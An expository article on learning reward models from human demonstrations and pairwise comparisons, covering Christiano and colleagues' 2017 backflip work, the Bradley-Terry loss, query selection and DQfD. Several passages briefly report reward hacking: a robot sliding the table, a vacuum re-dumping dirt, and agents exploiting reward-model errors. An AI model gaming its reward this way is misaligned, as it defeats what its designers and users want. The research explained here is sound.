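# Learning a reward model from demonstrations and preference comparisons

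## Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

Reward modelling is a method for training a machine learning system on a task that people can judge but cannot easily define with a formula. People demonstrate the task or choose the better of two attempts, and a model trained on these examples or choices predicts how good they would find a new attempt. A second system, the agent, then practises the task using those predictions as its score. The method is part of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Researchers have applied it to simulated robots, physical robot arms, video games and language models.

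### An agent and its reward

In Mountain Car, a small, standard test problem, a simulated car sits in a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the goal at the top of the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to gather speed. At each time step, the agent controlling the car receives an observation (the car's position and velocity) and picks an action, such as accelerating forwards or backwards. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from one run.

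The reward is a number the learning algorithm receives after each step. In Mountain Car it is −1 until the car reaches the top, so a run of 120 steps totals −120 and the best policy is the fastest one. These numbers are the algorithm's only information about what the designer wants. The algorithm tries actions and shifts the policy towards those that led to higher totals. This is hard because backing away from the goal at step 10 earns the same −1 as any other move and helps only much later. Working out which earlier actions produced a result is called the credit assignment problem.

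The reward for Mountain Car is easy to write because the goal is a place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of harder tasks, where the designer would need a formula over the robot's sensor readings and has no obvious way to write one. An approximate formula can reward the wrong behavior, and the results can then be bad even when the learning algorithm works correctly, as in the next three examples. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) describes two cases from earlier work, in which a simulated robot meant to slide a block across a table learned to slide the whole table, and a simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles. Similarly, a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning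 does best by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again.

### Learning from demonstrations

One remedy is to record a person demonstrating the task. Even a short drive shows the driver's speed, the gap to the next car and the timing of a merge. There are two main ways to use the recording.

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from each observation. It does not use a reward. Because the training data cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered, a mistake puts the policy in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose a clone has a 1 per cent chance of erring at each step and never recovers from an error. On average, it loses about half a step of a 10-step task, two steps of a 20-step task and 37 steps of a 100-step task. If it recovered immediately, it would lose an average of one step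 in the 100-step task.

Over short tasks, doubling the length roughly quadruples the loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that this quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can consult the expert along the way. How much this matters depends on the kind of action. For discrete actions, such as button presses, Foster and colleagues showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that a different training loss can, in some settings, remove the penalty for length. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, Simchowitz and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that errors can grow exponentially with task length even when the physical system is stable. They also found that demonstrations covering a wide range of situations avoid the problem. *Action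 Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, committing the policy to several actions at a time and collecting more exploratory data.

Inverse reinforcement learning puts the recording to a different use. It infers the reward function that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, and an agent then trains on that reward in the usual way. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their main difficulty was that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all, since every policy then scores equally well. Among the rewards that fit, they therefore looked for one that separates the demonstrator's policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement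 Learning* (2004), narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a car these might include its speed and whether it has hit a pedestrian. In symbols,

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi),$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ adds up the features along the trajectory $\xi$ and $w$ holds the unknown weights. Real demonstrators make mistakes, so a common version supposes only that better trajectories are more probable:

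$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta \, w \cdot \Phi(\xi)).$$

A large $\beta$ describes a nearly perfect demonstrator. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrations are random and carry no information about $w$.

Both methods need someone who can do the task. This is an obstacle on a robot arm with many joints because many remote controls have fewer degrees of freedom than the arm, as Palan and colleagues point out. A competent demonstration may also differ from what the person wants. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

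Learning from demonstrations can also limit how capable an agent becomes. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an agent that follows a person's example does not typically become strongly superhuman. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves somewhat more room for improvement than cloning, since an agent may pursue the inferred reward more skilfully than the demonstrator did, but the reward is still inferred from one person's performance, including its faults.

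### Learning from comparisons

The other source of information is an annotator's judgement. The annotator watches two clips, which are short segments of the agent's trajectories, and says which is better or that they are equal. This works for tasks that a person can judge but not perform. At least in principle, it also lets the agent become better at the task than the person training it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with a related kind of feedback, in which trainers approved or disapproved of single actions. The trainers also attempted the task themselves, and the agent ended up better at it than they were.

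A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note, which is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. Ten answers can therefore pick out one reward function from at most 1,024 candidates. Allowing "equal" as a third answer raises the limit to about 1.6 bits per answer. Many questions yield far less. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car whose preferred merging speed lies somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking the passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 splits the range in half, but no passenger can tell the two apart, so the answer is nearly random.

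Palan and colleagues describe comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. This is the usual argument for combining the two, using demonstrations to learn a rough reward model and comparisons to correct it.

### Work before 2017

Learning from human judgement predates the neural networks that made it well known. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch an agent and press one key for approval and another for disapproval. Their system, TAMER, fitted a model to the key presses and at each step took the action with the highest predicted approval. It did not add up approval over future steps, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer had already considered the consequences, which leaves credit assignment to the trainer.

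Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game, by which point several rival programs had learned nothing. After thousands of games, though, the best of those rivals cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. TAMER's model was linear and used features that Knox and Stone had designed by hand, and the trainer had to react almost immediately. In Mountain Car, the agent took a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label single actions, so the program spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

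Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), used comparisons of short clips starting from the same state. Their program kept a probability distribution over the policies the expert might have in mind and chose clips whose comparison would change that distribution most. In Mountain Car, the program needed more than 500 randomly chosen comparisons to do as well as it did with 50 chosen this way. However, the expert was a program that compared each clip with a target policy, which is also how the learner was built to interpret the comparisons, so the test was about as favourable as possible. The method also needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state.

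Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, because an expert can hardly write a reward for a swarm or demonstrate what it should do. Their expert instead ranked each new trajectory against the best one so far. On Mountain Car and a toy model of cancer drug dosing, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 rankings. Inverse reinforcement learning reached that level sooner, after about seven rounds on Mountain Car and two on drug dosing, but it started from an expert trajectory and APRIL did not. The expert was again a synthetic annotator, a program that answers using the true reward, the score the experimenters use to judge the result. Ranking whole trajectories of up to 1,000 steps also doesn't show which part of a trajectory earned its rank. Akrour and colleagues suggested fragments of trajectories as a subject for further work.

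By 2012 the main parts of the method existed, but only for small problems. An agent that learns an Atari video game from the screen may need thousands of hours of play, which is more than a person can watch, and there are no hand-made features to use. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues overcame much of this difficulty by using a neural network as the reward model and asking people to compare clips of one or two seconds. They used the method to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Their annotators gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. Because the clips were so short, they gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, using less than ten times as much human time.

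### The proposal of Leike and colleagues

A year later Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed the technique as a general way to get agents to act as their users intend. The reward model learns *what* to achieve from the user's feedback, and the agent learns *how* to achieve it by reinforcement learning on the model's predictions. Both processes run at the same time, so the user keeps judging the agent's current behaviour.

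Separating the reward model from the agent has practical advantages. The user doesn't have to give feedback on every step, because the reward model can evaluate the others. Researchers can replace the agent with a more capable one and keep the reward model. When something goes wrong, they can investigate whether the reward model is wrong or the agent has failed to optimise a good one. The learning algorithm also takes over credit assignment, the task of working out which actions led to the outcome. In Mountain Car, for example, a person only needs to see that the car got up the hill, and the algorithm has to discover that the car needed to reverse first.

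The proposal rests on two testable assumptions. The first is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Leike and colleagues reason that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning works well on concepts nobody can define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, if it has enough labelled examples. They also argue that a suitable reward function exists. If the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended is not empty, a function that gives reward only for histories in that set is suitable. They acknowledge that this argument establishes very little. The model must still be able to represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of feedback and get it right in situations that the feedback never covered.

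The second assumption is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Without it, a user could not train an agent to do anything beyond the user's own ability. Leike and colleagues support it with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take a very long time, while checking a proposed trip is quick. The analogy is helpful but makes human judgement seem too reliable, because a person glancing at a two-second clip can misjudge it, while the check on a trip is always correct.

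They acknowledge exceptions. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is no easier than answering it, unless the user also wants an explanation. An unaided person also cannot judge some outcomes, such as the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. For those cases, they suggest training assistants, also by reward modelling, to help with the evaluation. If an agent writes a novel, for example, assistants might summarise the plot and check the grammar. They leave open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate.

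A further objection came from Wei Dai, commenting on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the LessWrong post that announced the proposal. Dai pointed out that human judgement has proved reliable only in a narrow range of circumstances, and that a very capable agent might change the user's surroundings until that judgement fails. Leike agreed that the problem was important but considered it outside the scope of the paper, which concerns one agent and one user and also sets aside whose preferences should count. Dai did not accept that the problem could be left out, with some reason, because if the user's judgements stop making sense in strange enough conditions, it is unclear what it would mean for even a single agent to follow them.

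Leike and colleagues stress that success is not guaranteed, and they present the work as a set of research questions whose answers will show whether reward modelling can scale. One question, which they single out as possibly the method's greatest weakness, is whether agents can be kept from exploiting errors in the reward model to collect high predicted reward for behaviour that nobody wanted.

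## How comparisons train a reward model, with the backflip as example

The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. Both start from random settings, so at first the agent flails about and the predicted rewards mean nothing. Three processes then run at the same time:

- The policy acts in a simulated environment. The reward model gives each step a predicted reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
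- A program cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's trajectories and shows them to an annotator, who compares them.
- Another program adjusts the reward model to fit the annotator's answers so far.

No process waits for another, so the agent keeps practising while the annotator thinks.

A reward that changes during training causes problems for many learning algorithms. Some store old experience with the reward it earned and learn from it repeatedly, so the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose algorithms that learn from fresh behaviour, using trust region policy optimization for the robots and advantage actor-critic for the Atari games. They kept the usual settings for both, except that they adjusted a bonus for varied actions on the robots. Without enough variety, an agent can settle on one way of moving and never try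 the behaviour that a later version of the reward model would score highly.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the annotator's screen, which has two clips side by side and buttons for "left is better", "right is better", "it's a tie" and "can't tell". The robot clips last 1.5 seconds. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so the team used the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

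### From answers to rewards

The annotator judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues assume that the annotator behaves as if each step had a hidden reward, adds these up over the clip, and tends to prefer the clip with the higher total. Let $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ be the reward that the model predicts for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and let $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ be the totals for the two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first clip is

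$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp(\hat R_1)}{\exp(\hat R_1) + \exp(\hat R_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2))}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work much the same way. The gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, and a difference of 1 in total reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

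Suppose the reward model gives one clip a total reward of 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring clip is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.731. Totals of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability because their difference is also 1.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotator's actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over the set $\mathcal D$ of recorded comparisons:

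$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\mathcal D} \big[\, \mu \ln p + (1 - \mu) \ln (1 - p) \,\big].$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first clip, and $\mu$ records the actual answer. It is 1 if the annotator chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second. In the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.731$, or 0.313, if the annotator chose the clip with the higher total predicted reward, and 1.313 if they chose the other. In the second case, training raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip and lowers them in the rejected one.

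A single comparison doesn't show which steps made the preferred clip better. But the network gives similar rewards to similar steps, so over hundreds of comparisons, the kinds of steps that keep appearing in preferred clips end up with high rewards. For the backflip, these might be steps with fast backward rotation and the foot off the ground.

For a tie, $\mu$ is one half. The loss is then smallest when the two totals are equal, so training on a tie pulls them together. In the example, the loss for a tie would be 0.813, against a minimum of 0.693. If the annotator answers "can't tell", the system leaves the pair out of the database, so it has no effect on the totals. Two pendulums that have both fallen over are a tie. If a pendulum has swung off the side of the screen, the right answer may be "can't tell".

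Adding up rewards this way also assumes that the annotator does not care when in the clip something happens, and that no moment counts for more than its own reward. Both assumptions are doubtful for real people. They did little visible harm in training a single backflip, but became a problem when researchers tried to teach a double one.

### Allowing for mistakes

As the difference in totals grows, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance of a "wrong" answer ever closer to zero. People aren't like that. They press the wrong key now and then, however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

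$$0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

For totals of 1.5 and 0.5, the probability drops only from 0.731 to 0.708. The assumption matters much more when the model is confident and the annotator disagrees:

| Difference in totals | Annotator's choice | Loss, no random answers | Loss, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | higher total | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 1 | lower total | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 | higher total | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
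| 10 | lower total | 10.0 | 3.0 |

In the last row, the plain model gives the annotator's answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, for a loss of 10. With random answers allowed, the probability cannot fall below 5 per cent and the loss is about 3. The difference in training is even larger, because training responds to the slope of the loss. In the plain model the slope is almost 1, its maximum, so one accidental answer pushes the model strongly away from what it has learned. With the 10 per cent assumption the slope is below 0.001, and the accidental answer has almost no effect.

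Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a 5 per cent error rate on obvious pairs. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning to compare clips of a simulated hopping robot. Their answers contradicted the true reward 12.8 per cent of the time. That figure includes close calls, where the Bradley-Terry model already predicts mistakes, so it is compatible with a 5 per cent error rate on obvious pairs. It suggests that even specialists' answers need some allowance for error.

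### Learning from a few hundred answers

The reward model for the robots has two layers of 64 units, which is small by current standards, but it can still memorise a few hundred answers. It could then fit every recorded comparison and be useless on new clips.

One safeguard is to train three networks, or predictors, on different samples of the answers. If the database holds 900 answers, each predictor trains on 900 random draws from it, with repeats allowed. On average, about 37 per cent of the answers ($1/e$) are never drawn. Christiano and colleagues hold out this same fraction for each predictor as a validation set, which they use only to check the predictor. A much higher loss on the held-out answers than on the training answers suggests that the predictor is memorising. The program therefore adjusts a penalty on large network weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times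 the training loss.

The agent's reward is the average of the three predictors' outputs, after each is normalised. Normalisation is necessary because comparisons only determine differences in reward. If a predictor added 5 to the reward of every step, its totals for two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount, and its prediction of which clip the annotator prefers would not change. Two predictors can therefore make the same predictions about the annotator's choices and still produce very different rewards. Shifting each predictor's rewards to a mean of zero and rescaling them to a fixed spread makes them comparable and keeps them in a range that suits the learning algorithm.

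Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if every run lasts equally long. If a run can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the run, and a negative one rewards it for finishing quickly. This problem did not arise in the 2017 experiments because Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from all their tasks. They did so because stopping a run whenever the robot falls over would give the agent a hint that falling is bad, and they wanted it to learn the task from the annotator alone.

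### Choosing what to ask, and when

Many pairs of clips would waste the annotator's time, especially early on, when both may show a robot collapsing. So the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show. Each of the three predictors estimates which clip the annotator would prefer, and the system shows the pairs for which the estimates vary most.

Suppose the predictors estimate the chance that the annotator prefers the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, but the predictors have learned different things from the same answers, and the annotator can resolve their disagreement. If all three estimates are 0.5, the average is the same, but there is no disagreement to resolve, and the two clips may be about equally good.

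In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) compared this method with entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5 and so does not separate these two cases. With a synthetic annotator, both methods beat random selection on a four-legged walking robot, but neither helped on two simpler robots. Christiano and colleagues call their version a crude approximation and found that it made the agent perform worse on some tasks. They write that the system would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information, meaning how much the answer would improve the agent. Lee and colleagues explain that nobody computes this directly because it would require averaging over every trajectory the updated policy might produce.

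Another weakness is that predictors can disagree about something irrelevant to the task, and the method cannot detect this. *UBP2* (2026) makes a similar objection. It describes the usual selection methods as "largely reward-agnostic" and criticises them for searching only a small batch of candidates. Its alternative also takes the predicted preference into account and ranks pairs from the agent's entire stored experience.

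Kompatscher and colleagues let the annotator help choose the comparisons by picking groups of clips from a map of the agent's recent behaviour. In their example of a robot learning to walk, if the annotator only says that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. To learn to walk, it also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forwards against lying still. In their simulations, comparisons spread evenly from the worst behaviour to the best gave slightly better agents than the same number chosen by disagreement, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The simulated user also chose its comparisons using the true reward, which a real annotator can't look up.

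Disagreement is still widely used despite this. *AERO* (2026) applies it to learning from a fixed number of comparisons. Each member of an ensemble of Bradley-Terry reward models votes among the candidates, and a more even split counts as more uncertainty.

Researchers have also used disagreement between reward models to adjust the reward, in opposite directions. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites work that subtracts a penalty where the models disagree, which keeps the policy away from behaviour they may have scored wrongly. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) instead adds a bonus there, to send the policy into states where the predicted reward is uncertain. The bonus makes sense as long as people keep answering questions about those states. If the reward model were frozen, the bonus would steer the agent towards the states where the model's predictions are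 least reliable.

The timing of the questions matters as well. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collect a quarter of all comparisons from the untrained policy, so that the agent has a rough reward to start from. After $T$ steps of training, the rate of new questions is proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}.$$

The rate of questions halves after 2 million steps and falls to a quarter of its initial value after 6 million. Early answers are valuable because everything the agent learns builds on them. But some questions have to come later, because a skilled agent reaches situations that the early clips didn't show, and a reward model trained without answers about those situations can badly misjudge them.

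The Atari schedule is similar but slower, starting with 500 comparisons and halving the rate after 5 million steps. In Atari, the system also trains the reward model before the agent starts learning, because an agent that has practised on a meaningless reward may never recover. It keeps only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new answers still count enough when there are many old ones.

### Teaching the Hopper a backflip

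The best-known result of the 2017 work is a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated robot that looks like a jointed leg. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation for the current version of the simulation, describes a flat figure made of a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, joined by three hinges. At each step the policy receives 11 numbers, which give the torso's height and the angles and velocities of the torso and joints. It then outputs three torques, one for each hinge.

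The Hopper's normal task is to hop forwards. By default, a run ends as soon as the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, so a backflip would be cut off almost immediately. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings for other reasons, which also made the backflip possible.

An annotator watched pairs of clips and chose the one in each pair that came closer to a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip backwards, land upright and do it again. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work, adds that the robot had by then accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran much faster than real time.

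The evaluator had an hour for 900 comparisons, so each took at most four seconds on average. The 1,800 clips the evaluator watched add up to 45 minutes, or about 1 per cent of the agent's 70 hours.

For comparison, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. OpenAI published the code, which comes to

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v).$$

The main term, $\omega$, is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards. The rest of the formula multiplies it, so a robot that does not rotate gets no reward. The term $h$ is the height of the torso, and it makes the reward for rotating larger in the air than on the ground. The term $p$ is the mechanical power of the motors, which the code calculates by multiplying each joint's torque by its turning speed and adding the three results. This rewards a vigorous push. The last term, $v$, is the robot's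 backward speed, and it adds a little reward for travelling in the direction of the flip.

Rotating backwards at 5 radians per second earns 6.9 per step when the torso is at its starting height of 1.25 metres and the last two terms are zero. At a height of 2 metres, the same rotation earns 8.

The robot learned to flip with the formula, but OpenAI describes the result as "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. This may be because the formula has no term for landing on the foot or for coming to rest between flips. Also, if the motors brake hard enough against the movement of the joints, $p$ becomes so negative that the whole bracket drops below zero, and for that moment the robot earns reward for rotating *forwards*. It is unknown whether the agent ever exploited this loophole, but an annotator watching the clips would never have asked for forward rotation.

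Lee and colleagues later found the same contrast with a simulated walker. It could get the maximum score on a standard hand-written reward while using only one of its two legs. With 200 comparisons from people, it learned to walk on both.

The backflip is limited evidence, though. The authors, who knew exactly how the system worked, gave the feedback themselves. There was no true reward to measure the result against, and they judged success by watching the robot. They report neither how many attempts they made nor how often the trained agent lands its flips. They also judged for themselves that the hand-written version was less elegant, and two hours of work on one formula is unlikely to produce the best version anyone could write by hand. The demonstration shows that an hour of comparisons can teach a backflip, but it gives little evidence of how reliably this works or whether it would work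 for someone outside the team.

Christiano and colleagues taught two other new behaviours in the same way, again making the comparisons themselves. The Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons in under an hour. They also trained an agent to stay level with other cars in Enduro, an Atari racing game in which the player normally scores by overtaking. After roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the agent could do this for a substantial part of a run.

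The aim in Enduro conflicts with the game's own score, so the agent can only have learned it from the annotators. The learned behavior was less robust than the backflip appeared to be, since changes in the background scenery confused the agent. The Hopper's reward model receives exact heights and angles, whereas the one for Enduro receives four small images of the screen and can easily attach reward to the wrong part of the picture.

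### Later backflips

The backflip has since become an informal test for new methods. Lee and colleagues taught it with 50 comparisons in 2021, an eighteenth of the original number. They made two main changes. First, before asking for any comparisons, they had the agent explore by itself and rewarded it for reaching states unlike those it had already visited, so that even the first clips showed a variety of movements. Second, they recalculated the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changed. This kept the rewards up to date and let them use an algorithm that learns from old experience many times over. As in 2017, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and showed the result on video.

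Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, moved on to a double backflip, with two full turns in one jump. This exposes a weakness in adding up the rewards of single steps. Halfway through a turn, the robot is upside down and spinning, and it looks much the same whether this is its first turn or its second. Kim and colleagues therefore used a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict a reward $\hat r_t$ from everything in the clip up to step $t$. The network also gives each step a weight $w_t$, so that critical moments can count for more. The sum in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

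$$\sum_t w_t \, \hat r_t.$$

If all the weights are 1 and the reward ignores the past, the formula reduces to the original one. The agent learned the double backflip from 300 comparisons, which the authors again made themselves, in three rounds of 100. An agent with an ordinary reward model failed to learn it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the task needs a reward that depends on history, which may be slightly too strong. Kompatscher and colleagues report a double backflip from 1,032 comparisons, gathered in 34 minutes, and they used three networks of the same size as in 2017 without describing any provision for history. The Hopper's observations could explain this. Gymnasium lists the torso angle as having no upper or lower limit, so the observation at a single step may show how many turns the Hopper has made. The two teams may also have meant different things by a double backflip. Still,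 a reward that depends on history seems to have made the task much easier to teach.

Their 34 minutes can't be compared directly with the hour in 2017 either, because the annotator compared whole groups of clips and the system turned each answer into several pairs. With the same interface, the Half-Cheetah learned to stand up from 601 comparisons and a two-legged walker learned to do the splits from 616.

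*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) also uses the backflip, but replaces the person with a synthetic annotator that answers the questions without error and skips pairs that are nearly tied. This makes experiments easy to repeat, but a program can only answer if somebody has already written down what a good backflip is, and the task was originally used because that is hard to do.

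Writing a reward function for a backflip has become easier. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short instruction and a description of the robot in code, and it wrote a reward function without any comparisons. They watched 100 runs of an agent trained on it and agreed that all 100 were successful backflips, a more careful count than any of the comparison-based studies provide. OpenAI's formula had been public for six years and may have been in GPT-4's training data, but the same method also produced a front flip, with 99 successes out of 100.

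A written instruction can still be ambiguous. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, it lay upside down, and someone had to watch the video and explain the mistake before GPT-4 corrected the reward. Comparisons may therefore remain useful for things that people notice only by watching the behavior, even if a program can write the first draft of the reward.

People can also convey a backflip by showing one. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) started from one video. An annotator saw 0.3-second clips of it next to the agent's attempts at the same moment and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions served as the agent's reward.

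With 350 ratings, the Hopper managed two backflips in eight seconds. The 2017 method managed one with 350 comparisons. This is weak evidence that the video helped, because the 2017 method originally used far more comparisons (900) and the two results differ by only one flip. The video also came from a Hopper trained on a hand-written backflip reward, so in this test somebody had already solved the problem. That earlier agent scored 19,860 on the hand-written reward and the new one scored 3,365, although both did two flips, which is a further sign that that reward measured a good deal besides backflips.

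Gandhi and colleagues then replaced the video with a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip, and the Hopper learned the move from 365 ratings. This result is more impressive because a person has arms and two legs, so there is no simple way to match the person's joints to the robot's. The annotator had to decide what counted as the same movement in a very different body, and the network learned the correspondence from those ratings.

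## How demonstrations are added

A reward model learns little from comparisons when the agent has done nothing worth comparing. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores nothing until after a long series of ladders, ropes and jumps. An agent pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so the annotator sees pair after pair in which nothing useful happens. Comparisons also convey information slowly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the rate at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

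A demonstration contains thousands of actions and shows the agent parts of the task that it would not find by itself. But the designer has to decide what the demonstration is evidence of. If an expert jumps over a skull, that might mean that jumping is the right action there, that the expert cares about staying alive, or only that this run is better than most. The methods below interpret demonstrations differently, so they fail in different ways when the demonstrator is mediocre.

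### Copying the expert before the first comparison

The agent of Ibarz and colleagues uses a network to estimate action values. The value $Q(o,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ after observation $o$ and acts well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally takes a random one. It learns with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester and colleagues designed for games with a known score. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the score with a reward model.

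Training goes as follows:

1. An expert game tester plays between three and nine rounds of the game, which takes from 12 to 84 minutes depending on the game.
2. The policy trains on these recordings for 20,000 batches.
3. The policy plays the game. A program draws 500 random pairs of clips from the result, each clip 1.7 seconds long, and the annotator compares them.
4. The reward model trains on the answers for 50,000 batches.
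5. The policy trains on the recordings again, this time for 60,000 batches.
6. The agent plays 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed. The annotator compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches. This step repeats 500 times.

The full schedule uses 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps. Judging them would take about nine hours at 750 comparisons an hour, the rate that Ibarz and colleagues assume. The agent, the annotator and the reward model take turns, whereas in the 2017 system they worked at the same time. Human annotators judged a batch of comparisons about every six hours, and the agent went through roughly 12 rounds of practice between batches.

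Ibarz and colleagues chose the clips at random because choosing them by disagreement between several reward models, as in 2017, gave no better results and slowed training. They therefore used a single reward model, which takes the screen as input but not the agent's action.

Step 5 is needed, even though the policy has already trained on the same recordings, because of how the loss function works. The loss has two main parts. One makes the action values consistent with each other, so that the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what follows. This part needs a reward for every step, including the steps in the recordings. The other part encourages imitation and needs no reward.

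During step 2, no comparisons have been made yet, and the untrained reward model outputs small random numbers. The policy learns from the imitation part, while the part that depends on rewards adds only noise, which Ibarz and colleagues describe as a regulariser. This is enough to produce behaviour for the annotator to judge, but the policy has learned only which action the expert would choose, and its estimates of future reward are still based on random numbers. By step 5, the reward model has learned something from 500 answers, so the same recordings can teach the policy how much future reward to expect from the expert's actions.

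### Keeping the expert's actions ahead

The imitation part of the loss requires the expert's action $a_E$ to beat every other action by a margin. Its usual form is

$$J_E = \max_a \big[ Q(o,a) + m(a) \big] - Q(o,a_E),$$

where $m(a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for all others. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network gives jumping a value of 2.0 and moving left a value of 1.5. Jumping is already ahead, but with the margin added, moving left comes to 2.5, so the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero only when jumping leads by at least 1.

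The margin is needed because the recording shows only what happened after the jump, not what would have happened after a move to the left. If the network overestimates the value of moving left, no recorded experience corrects the mistake, and the agent would leave the expert's path at the first such error.

The margin strongly favors the expert's actions. Ibarz and colleagues scale the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, so a margin of 1 equals the reward from 20 steps at one standard deviation above the average. The agent can still learn to prefer other actions, because the margin is only one term in the loss and applies only to the recorded situations. But wherever the expert played badly, the margin counteracts what the agent learns from the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss during training. This helped in Enduro, where the expert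 was a poor player, but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depends on the demonstrations, so they kept the loss throughout training.

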